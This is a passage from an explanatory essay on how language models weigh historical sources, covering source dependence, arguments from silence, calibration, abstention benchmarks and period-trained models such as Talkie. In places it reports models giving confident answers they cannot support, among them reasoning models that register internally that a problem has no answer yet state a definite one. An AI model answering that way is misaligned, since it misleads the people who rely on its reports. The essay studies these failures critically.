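A model's own memory can act as an extra source. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with a suggested answer from either a calculator or the user. The models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they already tended to give it themselves. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common mistake 65.4% of the time, but comparable wrong answers 6.4% of the time.

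A model can mistake a repeated error for independent confirmation. Suppose it learned a wrong date from a popular textbook and then retrieves an article whose author took the date from that textbook. The article seems to confirm the date, but the model and the article both got it from the same book. Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that models which judge other models' work share training data and model families, so their errors need not be independent.

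Kawada and Kellis also tested how models respond to two messages that suggest the same answer. For someone who trusts both messages and knows they are independent, the second should shift the odds as much as the first. In the models, the second message shifted the odds 39% to 71% less than the first. When the second message was an exact repeat, the models largely discounted it, as they should.

So exact repetition had much less effect here than in the tests by Schuster and colleagues. Both studies tested the same two versions of Llama 3.1, so the difference is probably due largely to the task. A model can work out a sum for itself but can't work out an invented person's nationality. The models may also have been right to discount the second message, since nobody told them that the user had worked out the answer without the calculator.

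### From invented scenarios to real documents

Experimenters have good reasons to invent their material. A model can't have read about an imaginary binder, so its answer has to come from the evidence it is given. The experimenters can also swap two sources' records and leave everything else alone, which is impossible with real chronicles. Above all, many of these tests state who copied whom, which makes them easier than historical work in that respect. A model that ignores copying described in the prompt is unlikely to account for copying it has to discover.

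However, the tests leave out most of what historians use. Historians have no record showing that a medieval chronicler was right in seven of eight earlier cases, so they have to judge him by his position and motives. A model prone to source decontextualisation would ignore these. Many of the tests also allowed only a letter or a single word as an answer, whereas a historian may leave a question open. A model with room to reason might weigh the sources better than these scores suggest.

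Good scores prove even less, because a model that does the arithmetic perfectly when told how far two reports depend on each other may still fail to notice the dependence when it isn't told.

Existing tests with real documents don't measure whether models check that their sources are independent. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models web pages that disagreed on 100 contentious questions. About half of the claims in the models' answers were supported by one page and contradicted by another. Asking for a balanced answer hardly changed this. The test shows that models often pass over disagreement among their sources, but it didn't measure whether the pages on each side were independent.

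Metales and colleagues sampled 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. A program that compares wording found that 18.9% had a near-copy in another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication. The program detected 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

They then tried comparing names, numbers and other specific details. Someone who rewrites an article usually keeps these, while a reporter who goes to the scene gathers new ones. This method detected 91% of the reworded articles and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But when two journalists had worked from the same agency story or press release, it detected the connection in only 11 of 63 pairs, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. Chroniclers who copied an older chronicle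 likewise added what they knew about their own abbey.

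## Uncertainty and gaps in the record

Even after historians have worked out which of their sources are independent, the evidence may not settle the question. They then have to tell readers how unsure they are and why.

Suppose a historian wants to know whether the council of a small Baltic port banned the export of rye in 1697. She could be unsure for four different reasons:

- Evidence is missing. The council's minutes burned, and no surviving document mentions exports either way.
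- The evidence conflicts. A merchant complains in a letter that he may not ship his rye, but the toll register shows rye leaving the harbour that month.
- The evidence allows a range of dates. A copy of the ban survives without a date, and it names a mayor who held office from 1694 to 1701.
- Historians disagree about what the evidence means. They accept that the council passed the ban in 1697, but some think it wanted to feed the poor, and others that it wanted cheap grain for its brewers.

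A model could answer "50%" in all four situations, but the figure would mean something different in each. If the minutes burned, 50% is only a starting guess, and the historian should look for other records. If the letter and the register conflict, 50% is based on two good documents, and she should find out which is misleading. Perhaps the merchant's rivals had a licence.

A single percentage can't describe what she knows from the undated copy. If the council was equally likely to have passed the ban in any of the mayor's eight years, there is a 12.5% chance that it did so in 1697 and a 50% chance that it had done so by the end of that year. The council almost certainly passed the ban between 1694 and 1701, and this range is more informative than either percentage. The council may also have had both motives, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 100%.

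Historical questions often combine these kinds of uncertainty. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues note in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* that estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population run from 50 million to over 150 million, because the evidence is thin and experts draw different inferences from it. A model that answers "about 100 million" leaves out both the thin evidence and the disagreement.

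### When silence is evidence

Missing evidence can count as evidence. In an argument from silence, someone concludes that an event did not happen because no source mentions it. The argument is sound only if somebody would have recorded the event, the record would have survived, and somebody has looked for it properly.

Valla's argument about coins meets all three conditions. Rulers of Rome struck coins in their own names, so a pope who had taken over from Constantine would surely have done so too. Gold coins also last, so if the popes had struck 100,000 and only one in a thousand survived, collectors would still have about a hundred. Valla and other collectors had looked through many coins from those years and had never seen one struck by a pope.

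The absence of the Great Wall from Marco Polo's book does not show that he never reached China, although this is a popular argument. Most of the wall that tourists visit dates from the Ming dynasty, which came to power more than 70 years after he left China. The older walls were largely earthworks, many of them in ruins, so he had little reason to describe them.

Suppose a historian thinks there is a 50% chance that an event happened, then searches for a mention of it and finds none. If the event happened, there was a 90% chance that somebody recorded it, an 80% chance that the record survived and a 90% chance that her search would find it. Multiplying these gives a 65% chance of finding a mention, so she would find nothing 35% of the time even if the event took place. If it never took place, she would find nothing, leaving aside false reports. She should therefore lower her estimate from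 50% to about 26%. If the three chances were 30%, 10% and 50%, she should lower it only to 49.6%.

Models have most trouble with the third condition. A model that answers from its weights has not searched any records. When ChatGPT told Waddington that Goebbels never mentioned *Der Giftpilz*, it was in effect arguing from silence without a search, and the diary proved it wrong. A model with retrieval has searched some records, but perhaps not many. The European Parliament's chatbot covers only 5% of the archive's documents. If a record is equally likely to be in any document, a perfect search of that 5% that finds nothing should lower a historian's estimate that the record exists only from 50% to about 49%.

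### Present, absent and inferred

HiST-LLM, the test by Hauser and colleagues, measures whether models can separate what the evidence shows from what historians infer. It uses the Seshat Global History Databank, in which researchers have recorded features of past societies since 2011. Each question names a society, a period and a feature, such as writing, and offers four answers: present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent. "Inferred" means that direct evidence is lacking or sparse but indirect evidence suggests the feature was present or absent. Some of the "inferred absent" answers presumably rest on arguments from silence that specialists thought sound.

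In August 2024, the team tested seven models on about 36,000 questions covering some 600 societies. Scores ranged from 33.6% for Llama-3.1-8B to 46.0% for GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team calculated each model's accuracy separately for each of the four possible answers and averaged the results, so that a model could not raise its score by favouring the most common answer.

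That precaution mattered, because "present" was the correct answer to 47% of the questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, an online record of the models' answers, gives their plain accuracy as 39% to 53%. A program that always answered "present" would have scored higher than two of the seven models.

Most of the models' difficulty seems to have been in knowing whether a society had a feature at all, rather than in distinguishing evidence from inference. When the only answers were "present" and "absent", the models scored 57.6% to 63.2%, and guessing would score 50%. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the best result was 26.4 with these two answers and 28.0 with four.

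These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of experts, but they didn't test any historians, and most specialists would struggle with questions about a society outside their field. The test also can't show whether a model would answer "unknown" when it should, because that was not one of the four options.

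### When it pays to guess

Calibration is the match between how confident a speaker is and how often the speaker is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain it with a weather forecaster. Of the days on which she gives a 70% chance of rain, about 70% should turn out wet. (A forecaster who announced the yearly average every morning would also be calibrated, but nobody would need her.)

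Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence available does not settle the question. How sure somebody should be before answering depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose an examiner gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for no answer, and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, where she chooses t between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering earns on average:

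p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is more than 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − pt > t − pt, and adding pt to both sides gives p > t. So a candidate should answer only when their confidence is greater than t.

If the confidence threshold t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A candidate who is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one who is 60% sure loses 0.6 points. But most exams don't deduct points for mistakes, so t is zero. Guessing then always scores better on average than leaving a blank, which earns nothing. Even an answer with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average.

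In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that models keep guessing because developers choose and adjust them according to their scores on standard tests, which rarely reward admitting uncertainty. Of the ten popular tests the paper reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give a little.

Such tests also penalize vague answers. The paper contrasts the answers "September 30" and "Sometime in autumn". Similarly, a historian who dated the rye ban to 1694–1701 would get no marks if the answer key listed 1697, while someone who picked a year at random from that range would have a one in eight chance of being right.

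On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer mistakes. Ranking the two by accuracy would therefore favor o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini is the better choice for historical work.

By this argument, a developer who pursues accuracy could end up with a model that guesses. We can't tell from it how much of the guessing in today's models comes from grading. Naboulsi's experiment on invented references also left a related idea unproven.

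Kalai and colleagues also identify a cause of error unrelated to grading. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model has to learn each one separately. They prove that a model trained only to predict text should get at least about as large a share of these facts wrong as the share that appears only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They give obituaries and town meeting notes as likely places for such facts, and historians use both regularly.

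Developers can also reward calibration during training, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes. The model states its confidence with each answer and scores 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the square of the gap between that number and its stated confidence. A model with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.64 on average if it states 80%, but 0.60 if it states 100%. Absurd answers given with 0% confidence are perfectly calibrated but score 0, while an answer with a probability p of being right scores p² on average if the model states that probability. The reward therefore still favors answers that are more likely to be right.

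### Old weather and disputed history

Calibration is hard to measure on historical questions because many of the answers are unknown. Researchers can instead compare models with specialists, or check whether a model declines questions it has no way of answering.

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, compared six models with climate historians. Each model read 702 passages from chronicles, newspapers and weather records, mostly in German and dating from 1500 to 2000, and rated how warm the month described had been, from −3 to +3. All six models' ratings rose relative to the specialists' as the texts got later, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. Over five centuries that adds up to 0.65 to 1.7 points, so a historian who relied on the models would see more warming than the specialists' ratings show.

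This drift accounts for only 1% to 5% of the variation in the models' errors, but it matters more than its size suggests because averaging many texts tends to cancel out random errors but not a drift. Creanga and Dinu suspect that the models had absorbed the idea of a warming world and that this overrode the text. When they removed explicit dates from the passages and retested four of the models, the drift hardly changed. However, the passages kept their old spelling, so the models could probably still estimate each text's age.

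The models had to give a number every time. One passage reported a flood in July 1983, a month that specialists rate +3 for warmth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated it about −1. A report of a flood may contain nothing about heat, in which case the right answer was that the passage didn't show how warm the month had been. The models' errors are therefore partly due to the fact that they couldn't decline to answer.

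Models can also be inconsistent on questions of interpretation that historians dispute. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that models took different positions on such questions when asked in Romanian, Hungarian and Russian. Their positions also changed with the format of the question, and even when the same question was repeated. A historian would report that scholars disagree and explain why, but somebody who asks a model once, in one language, may get one side with no sign that there is another.

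Asking a model the same question many times and counting the answers wouldn't fix this. If six out of ten runs produce a yes, that doesn't mean 60% of historians agree or that the claim has a 60% chance of being true.

### Stating the cost of a mistake

Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can weigh the risk of answering. In the 2026 study, they tried this on four leading models from late 2025 using SimpleQA, which includes historical questions such as when Santa Anna was vice president. They also tried having the model answer twice, compare the answers and abstain if they disagree.

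The table gives the average score per question when a mistake costs 1 point:

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Both measures helped every model. The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. When the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

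Historians can easily copy the check, but with no scoring rule stated, it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would put off a developer who wanted a high score. It also can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, such as a wrong date learned from a popular textbook.

Smaller models seem to respond to the wording of the rule but hardly at all to the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. With the threshold t at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it or left it unchanged.

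Without the line, some versions declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, in the worst case on 40% of the questions. A candidate whose confidence stayed the same would have no good reason to do this.

Moon also separated judging whether an answer was correct from deciding whether to give it. The models had to answer every question and then judge, in a fresh chat, whether each answer was correct. Moon adjusted these judgements using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold outside the model. At t = 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. The same models had answered only 7% when they could say "I abstain", so they had abstained on many questions they could have answered correctly.

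The adjustment worked less well on unfamiliar material. Moon fitted it to one set of trivia questions and then applied it to another that includes obscure subjects. With t at 0.75, the result was worse than answering nothing. A historian who has learned how far to trust a model on the French Revolution should not expect it to be as reliable on a more obscure subject, such as the history of a Baltic port.

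### Can a model say that nothing is known?

DeepSeek's reply to Sand showed that a chatbot can admit ignorance, contrary to the Red Cross notice, and a much larger test confirms this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable. The models abstained almost perfectly on one set about things that nobody knows, but on a set of medical questions they almost never abstained when they should have.

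So even models from 2024 and early 2025 could say that something is unknown, but this good result comes from few questions. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), the set of unknowns has only 46 questions, some of which do have answers, and a set on history has 78. Kirichenko and colleagues also counted an answer with caveats as an abstention, and the model that did the counting agreed with human annotators only 88% of the time.

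Training two models to reason at length made them abstain from answering 24% less on average than comparable models without that training. They often made up missing details and gave a definite answer, even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models register internally that a problem has no solution, but fail to say so in their answers. Newer models may do better, since Claude Opus 4.8 often declined requests for references.

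OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, points out that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find, but that models can abstain instead of making things up. These points don't settle what a model should say when it abstains. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes questions that nobody could answer from those that a particular model can't answer. Historians need to know which kind they are facing, because they can stop looking if no record exists but should try the archive if the model just hasn't come across one.

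DeepSeek was right to tell Sand that there were no widely known records of Setsuko's diary, but it would have been wrong to say that no such diary existed. ChatGPT made that kind of mistake about Goebbels. Models can give negative answers, but they may have no grounds for them. A model that hasn't searched can honestly report only that it can't answer. One that has searched can name the collections it covered, so the reader can judge whether finding nothing there is evidence that the record doesn't exist.

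### Conjecture about people the archive leaves out

Some historians object that a strict rule against going beyond the sources favours people who left records. Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of slavery and its aftermath, made this case in a 2008 essay about Venus, a girl who died on a slave ship and whose name is almost all the archive preserves of her. Slave traders and owners decided what to write down. They would not have recorded an enslaved girl's thoughts, so the lack of a record is not evidence about what she thought.

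Hartman's answer is critical fabulation, which means telling stories about what might have happened, within the limits of the surviving evidence and without presenting them as fact. This is slow because the writer has to read many scattered records. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) propose that language models could help by suggesting several possible ways to fill a gap, which a human scholar would then judge.

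Sui and colleagues tested the idea on a collection of Black writing that includes interviews, letters and trial transcripts. They removed every document that a set of open models had probably seen in training, and chose 156 people whose names hardly appear in that training data. OpenAI's model o3 then wrote a timeline of each person's life from the remaining documents, typically with six events. The researchers hid one event, told the model being tested roughly when it had happened, and asked what it was.

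GPT-5-chat did best, with 59.7% correct, and most models scored below 50%. Prompts designed to make models invent more freely often improved the scores. The models were best at guessing a person's role, such as a job or an office. They were worst at guessing thoughts and opinions, which the records of slavery most often leave out, and were right about these 24.9% of the time.

"Correct" here means a program rated the guess as similar enough in meaning to the hidden event, so a guess could pass with some details wrong. The researchers could also only test recorded events, because they needed a record to mark the answers against, and unrecorded events may be different in kind. A model will tend to suggest what usually happened to people in a similar position, but many of the people Hartman wants to recover matter to historians because their lives did not follow the usual course.

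A wrong conjecture can still be useful if readers know it is a conjecture. The more serious objection is that labels get lost, even when nobody lies. Suppose a museum publishes a model's account of a laundress's life under the heading "Conjecture". A student copies one paragraph into an essay without the heading. A search system later retrieves the essay, and another model cites it as evidence that the laundress ran away in 1851, which was only the first model's guess.

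Even a label beside the text may have no effect. When Metales and colleagues tested two small models, a note identifying three reports as a single wire story made no difference. Sui and colleagues recognise the danger but leave tracking the source of each statement to future work.

Writers can make the label harder to lose by putting the doubt into each sentence, as in "She may have run away in 1851", because a heading is more likely to be lost when the text is copied. Offering several versions, as proposed, also helps. If one story has her run away and another has her buy her freedom, a reader who sees both can't mistake either for a record. But a summary can still keep one version and drop the "may", so the museum should also publish the documents behind the account and state which of its events appear in them.

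## Whether a model's answer is itself evidence

Readers at least know how to take a model's story about a laundress when it is headed "Conjecture." Most of what models write has no such heading, so readers have to work out what kind of writing it is before they can decide what it proves.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot what Victorians thought of the workhouse, and the model answers from its weights that most thought it cruel but necessary. After 1834, English law offered many destitute people help only if they moved into a workhouse, where conditions were deliberately harsh. The student could treat the model's answer as a witness's testimony, an entry in a reference work or a reading from an instrument, and it would need different support in each case before it counted as evidence.

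### Testimony, reference work or instrument

Testimony comes from somebody who learned of something and vouches for it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that a model trained on text can pass on what people testified but is not itself a witness, because it takes no responsibility for what it asserts. The paper also predicts that training preserves the gist of what many people said better than who said it. If so, the workhouse answer is hearsay from unidentified people. A historian needs to know who they were, since a ratepayer, a workhouse master and a pauper would probably have given very different accounts.

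Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, applies two conditions from the philosophy of testimony, reference and causation, to models' statements about their own minds. Roughly, the words must be about the thing they seem to report, and that thing must have helped cause them. Victorian opinions helped cause the workhouse answer through books, scans and training. But so did modern textbooks and reviews of films of *Oliver Twist*, and nobody can tell from the answer which contributed more. To use the answer as testimony, a historian would have to show that the model would have answered differently if Victorians had thought differently.

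Readers trust an encyclopedia on events its contributors never witnessed because the contributors worked from sources, an editor checked their work, and everybody sees the same page and can complain about a mistake. A model's answer has no editor and may change when the user rephrases the question. Testing could still show that it is as accurate as an encyclopedia on simple facts. Even then, it would be like a secondary source. It could lead a historian to documents about the workhouse, but she wouldn't count it as additional evidence beside them.

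People trust a thermometer because somebody has checked its readings against known temperatures, and some researchers hope to measure past attitudes with language models in a similar way. Devereaux (2026), in *Success Without Measure*, objects that a method can score well on surviving texts without measuring anything in the minds of the people who wrote them. The measurement needs a test that it could fail. For example, a researcher might use a model to estimate how strongly the poor of each district feared the workhouse, then check how many destitute families there refused to enter it. Checking the estimates against more Victorian books would show only that the model can predict Victorian writing.

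In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026), Thierry Poibeau orders such claims from textual to discursive to population-level. A textual claim might be that pamphlets of the 1840s often compared workhouses to prisons. A discursive claim might be that reformers and officials argued about workhouses in different terms. "Most Victorians thought the workhouse cruel" is a population-level claim, so it needs evidence about people who never published anything. Poibeau argues that models trained on historical text represent the surviving archive, not the minds of people in the past.

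*Grounding Without Corrective Control* discusses a proposal to treat chatbot output instead as a prop in a game of make-believe, where a sentence can be correct in the game but false about the world. This describes "talk to a Victorian" chatbots quite well. Whatever else it is, a model's answer is also a primary source on the model that produced it. A historian in 2080 who studies what people learned from chatbots in 2026 will want the exact wording, the prompt and the name of the model.

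### Models that stop in 1913 and 1930

An anachronism is something in an account of a period that belongs to a later one, like the mention of Constantinople that showed that the Donation was forged. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), an essay by Ted Underwood and two colleagues, warns that modern models may bring modern knowledge, assumptions, style and norms into their accounts of the past, even when people prompt them carefully. Training a model only on old text avoids this in principle, but the essay calls it an expensive, brute-force solution.

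In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain the appeal of training a model only on text from the period being studied. A modern model's training data covers the Second World War, so the model can't assess the Munich Agreement as people did in 1938, and neither can a historian. A user can tell the model to ignore later events, but those events still influence its weights. A model trained only on Victorian text avoids this problem because its training data contains no later events. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes such a model as having no information about the aeroplane, whereas a modern model has to answer as if it had none.

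Two teams released large models of this kind in 2026. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained Talkie on 260 billion tokens published before 1931, a cutoff they chose because of American copyright law (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They describe Talkie as the largest such model they know of.

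Text from after the cutoff date still gets into these models' training data, sometimes because a source is misdated. TypewriterLM correctly answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, five years after its training text should have ended. Luo and colleagues traced the probable source to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. The catalogue listed the serial under the date of its first volume, so their filter let later volumes through. Langlois and Seignobos would have called this a failure of external criticism. Talkie can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

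Teaching a model to converse adds more modern influence, because most examples of chatbot conversation are modern. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made from the words of a pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". Levine and colleagues began with old etiquette books and letter-writing manuals, but then had Claude grade Talkie's replies. They acknowledge that this made Talkie's behaviour less true to the period. After the same process, a smaller version wrote its replies as listicles.

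Luo and colleagues tested the cutoffs by asking several models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Talkie's conversational version gave the right year and some further correct detail for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and none of the later ones. The best TypewriterLM version did so for 6.2% of the earlier events and 0.1% of the later ones. So the cutoffs mostly work, but a model that recalls only 6% of the events before its cutoff would also fail to recall most later events that had leaked into its training data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the test also can't detect modern values.

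A cutoff excludes only text written after it. Talkie's training text covers Victoria's reign and the three decades after it, so its answers about the workhouse of 1840 can draw on 90 years of hindsight. Benjamin Breen, the historian whose tests of document reading Willison described, also tried Talkie before its release. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* he reports that he asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. In another exchange, its answers gave Buchanan as the American president and Lincoln as his expected successor.

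### What the printed record leaves out

Even with no leaks, a period model could learn only from texts that survive. In a hypothetical town, 80 of every 100 people hate the workhouse and 20 approve of it, but the 20 are richer and ten times as likely to get into print. For every 80 printed opinions against the workhouse there will be 200 in favour, so only 29% of printed opinions are hostile. A model that learned this printed record perfectly would estimate hostility in the town at 29%. More books of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 80%.

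A historian who has the documents can correct for some of this because she can see who wrote each one. A model's weights contain no record of who wrote each document, so she can't correct the model's answer in the same way.

The real collections are lopsided too. Harvard's library supplied 97.7% of TypewriterLM's text, while proceedings of the Old Bailey, the London criminal court where many ordinary people spoke, supplied 0.07%. When Breen asked Talkie 70 times for its profession, age and home, the people it described were overwhelmingly male and surprisingly often Londoners, with professions such as physician, journalist and gentleman. Paupers wrote to the authorities about workhouses, but mostly by hand, and Talkie's makers list only printed text.

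### Testing models against period texts

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can answer as a writer of a given time and place would have. They were partly concerned about casual users who ask a model "what Victorians thought about" a social problem. Their 866 questions cover English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930, and nearly all the correct answers come word for word from 187 period texts, including diaries, textbooks, novels and trial records. They avoided famous authors, whose words models may have memorised, and added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and works published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo.

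The questions ask a model to restore missing text (359 questions), write a passage or a line of dialogue (273), supply a fact (94), draw an inference (78) or abstain (62). Each comes with a description of the source. One asks how Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, might have answered in 1922 if asked how central the British official Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. Basu had written that Indians came first, having founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous minute. One of the wrong answers, taken from a colonial government report of 1882, credits Macaulay. Both are real opinions from the period, so a question about "what Victorians thought" needs to specify whose opinion it means.

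For an abstention question, the model has to recognise that the author whose perspective it takes could not have known the answer. One such question asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the perspective of a 1924 textbook for radio hobbyists. The antenna has advantages, but nobody had one until the 1940s, so the correct reply is "insufficient information". The prompt tells models that they may give this reply, which makes the task easier than noticing an anachronism unprompted.

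Free-form answers are hard to score because many different answers could be right. For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the tested model's answer with the real one without being told which is which, and the tested model passes if its answer is judged at least as good. In checks with known answers, Sonnet made the wrong decision less than 5% of the time.

Answers to the other 346 questions, including all those that ask for a passage or dialogue, can earn partial credit. Claude Sonnet 5 first compares the real answers and three to seven wrong or weaker ones in pairs, choosing whichever fits the context better. A program uses the results to give each answer a strength, much as chess players get ratings. If two answers have strengths a and b, the first should win with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). The model's answer then goes through the same comparisons, and its score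 depends on how far its strength falls below the real answers' average strength. An answer that matches this average scores 0.90.

One question asks a US Army engineer in 1861 whether rifled guns will replace smooth-bore ones. Two real answers have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, and GPT-4o's answer has a strength of −1.65, so even the weaker real answer should beat it about 95% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.159. It wrote that both types would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", and Underwood and colleagues think this probably counted against it, because an engineer in 1861 could not be so confident about the outcome.

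The scores below are out of 100. The last column includes the abstention questions:

| Model | Restoring text | Writing in context | Facts, inference and abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (conversational) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

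The newest commercial models perform far better than Talkie, although Talkie beats GPT-4o at writing in context. Underwood and colleagues give no separate score for abstention, but GPT-6 Astra lost so few points in the last column that it must have abstained correctly on most of those questions. GPT-6 Astra could also imitate a period's style closely enough that a program usually dated its writing to within four years of the target.

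Writing in context is the task closest to the workhouse question, and the best models still score well below 90 on it. They tend to exaggerate whatever now seems old-fashioned, with too many *thees* and *thous* and improbably pious women. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that GPT-5.4 had the wrong author and date for each question, its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The right description clearly helps, but a model can apparently get most of its score without it.

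A second test, which measured how probable each model made the real answer compared with the wrong ones, ranked the models differently. The researchers could run it only on models with public weights, which excluded the commercial ones. Talkie's base version, which has had no training in conversation, came first. It gave the real answer the highest probability on 39.5% of the questions about missing text, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same size trained on web pages. Training on old text therefore seems to help a model reflect how people wrote. A researcher could use such a model to measure how the probability of a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book changes by decade or country, but Underwood and colleagues say that no model they tested is good enough yet.

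They also asked each model to choose between the real text and each of its own answers that had scored below 0.5. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose the real text 71% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Underwood and colleagues suggest that convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on their own answers, rather than from models kept ignorant of the present. That is a reasonable hope, but the models in this test had a real passage to compare with their own. A student who asks about the workhouse has only the model's answer, and the experiment doesn't show that a model could spot a weak answer without the real text.

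The judges also deserve some caution. On 90 pairs of answers, the partial-credit scores agreed with human readers 68.9% of the time, about as often as two readers agreed with each other (66.7%). Modern readers have no direct experience of 1861 either. Underwood and colleagues accept that their test favours elite experience, because the correct answers come mostly from published writing. In Devereaux's terms, a high score would support claims about what people wrote but would not settle what most people thought.

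### The case against voices of the past

*The Archive is Not a Toy*, an article by Polay, Farr and Jack on the website Active History, objects to how Talkie's makers introduced it, which was by asking readers whether they had ever daydreamed about talking to someone from the past. The article argues that Talkie's training text probably comes mostly from white, male and elite writers, so that it speaks for the past "in the voice of its narrowest slice". Much was never printed, much of what was printed is not online, and most digitised manuscripts have no transcription. Historians treat such gaps as evidence of who had the power to keep records, but a chatbot's fluent answer gives no sign that anything is missing.

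Polay and colleagues report that when Talkie was asked whether it would let a black professor teach its child, it refused and defended segregation. In another answer, it said women were intellectually inferior to men. The researchers fear that casual users will take such answers as what everyone believed in 1930.

The critics can't measure how narrow the collection is because Talkie's makers have not released it. One of them, Chloë Farr, met two of the makers five months before the release and feels that they ignored her questions about gaps, so the article is partly a personal complaint. The critics' wish for stronger safeguards on what Talkie writes is also hard to reconcile with their concern for history. Plenty of people published the opinions those safeguards would block, and if Talkie never expressed them, it would misrepresent the printed record in a new way. Their proposal to change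 the warning is better. It currently flags an answer as "potentially inappropriate", and they want it to explain that the answer is incomplete and reflects a narrow perspective at best.

People change their minds about the past after talking to Talkie. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people chat with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and then predict how it would judge morally disputed situations. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral than they are now. Yakura and colleagues state that talking to such a model does not establish what people in 1930 believed. But if Talkie overrepresents the bigotry of one class, some participants may have revised their opinion of those people too far.

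### Suggestions to check in documents

Breen agrees with much of this. He writes that period models do not replace historical sources, and that asking one about Lincoln's private feelings produces historical fiction. He values them as "new ways in" to the sources, which might show what authorities, words and associations came readily to writers of a period. (He helped to test Talkie as a volunteer, so he is not a neutral judge.)

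A period model might, for example, keep mentioning a fear of dissection when it completes sentences about the workhouse. That would puzzle a historian who didn't know that an act of 1832 let anatomists dissect the unclaimed bodies of people who died there. She could then search newspapers, petitions and paupers' letters for the same fear, and would lose only an afternoon if she found nothing.

Such suggestions can easily mislead anyone who skips the search. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM what "wheel" meant, it described a disk "revolved by a locomotive". That may be a clue to how much railways occupied nineteenth-century writers, but it doesn't show that Victorians had stopped associating wheels with carts. The suggestions will also favour whatever people printed often, so they are likely to be less useful to a historian looking for opinions that seldom reached print.

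If she finds the fear of dissection in three newspapers, she should cite the newspapers. The model's answer doesn't count as a fourth source, because the model may have learned the association from one of them.

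## Complete research tasks carried out by models

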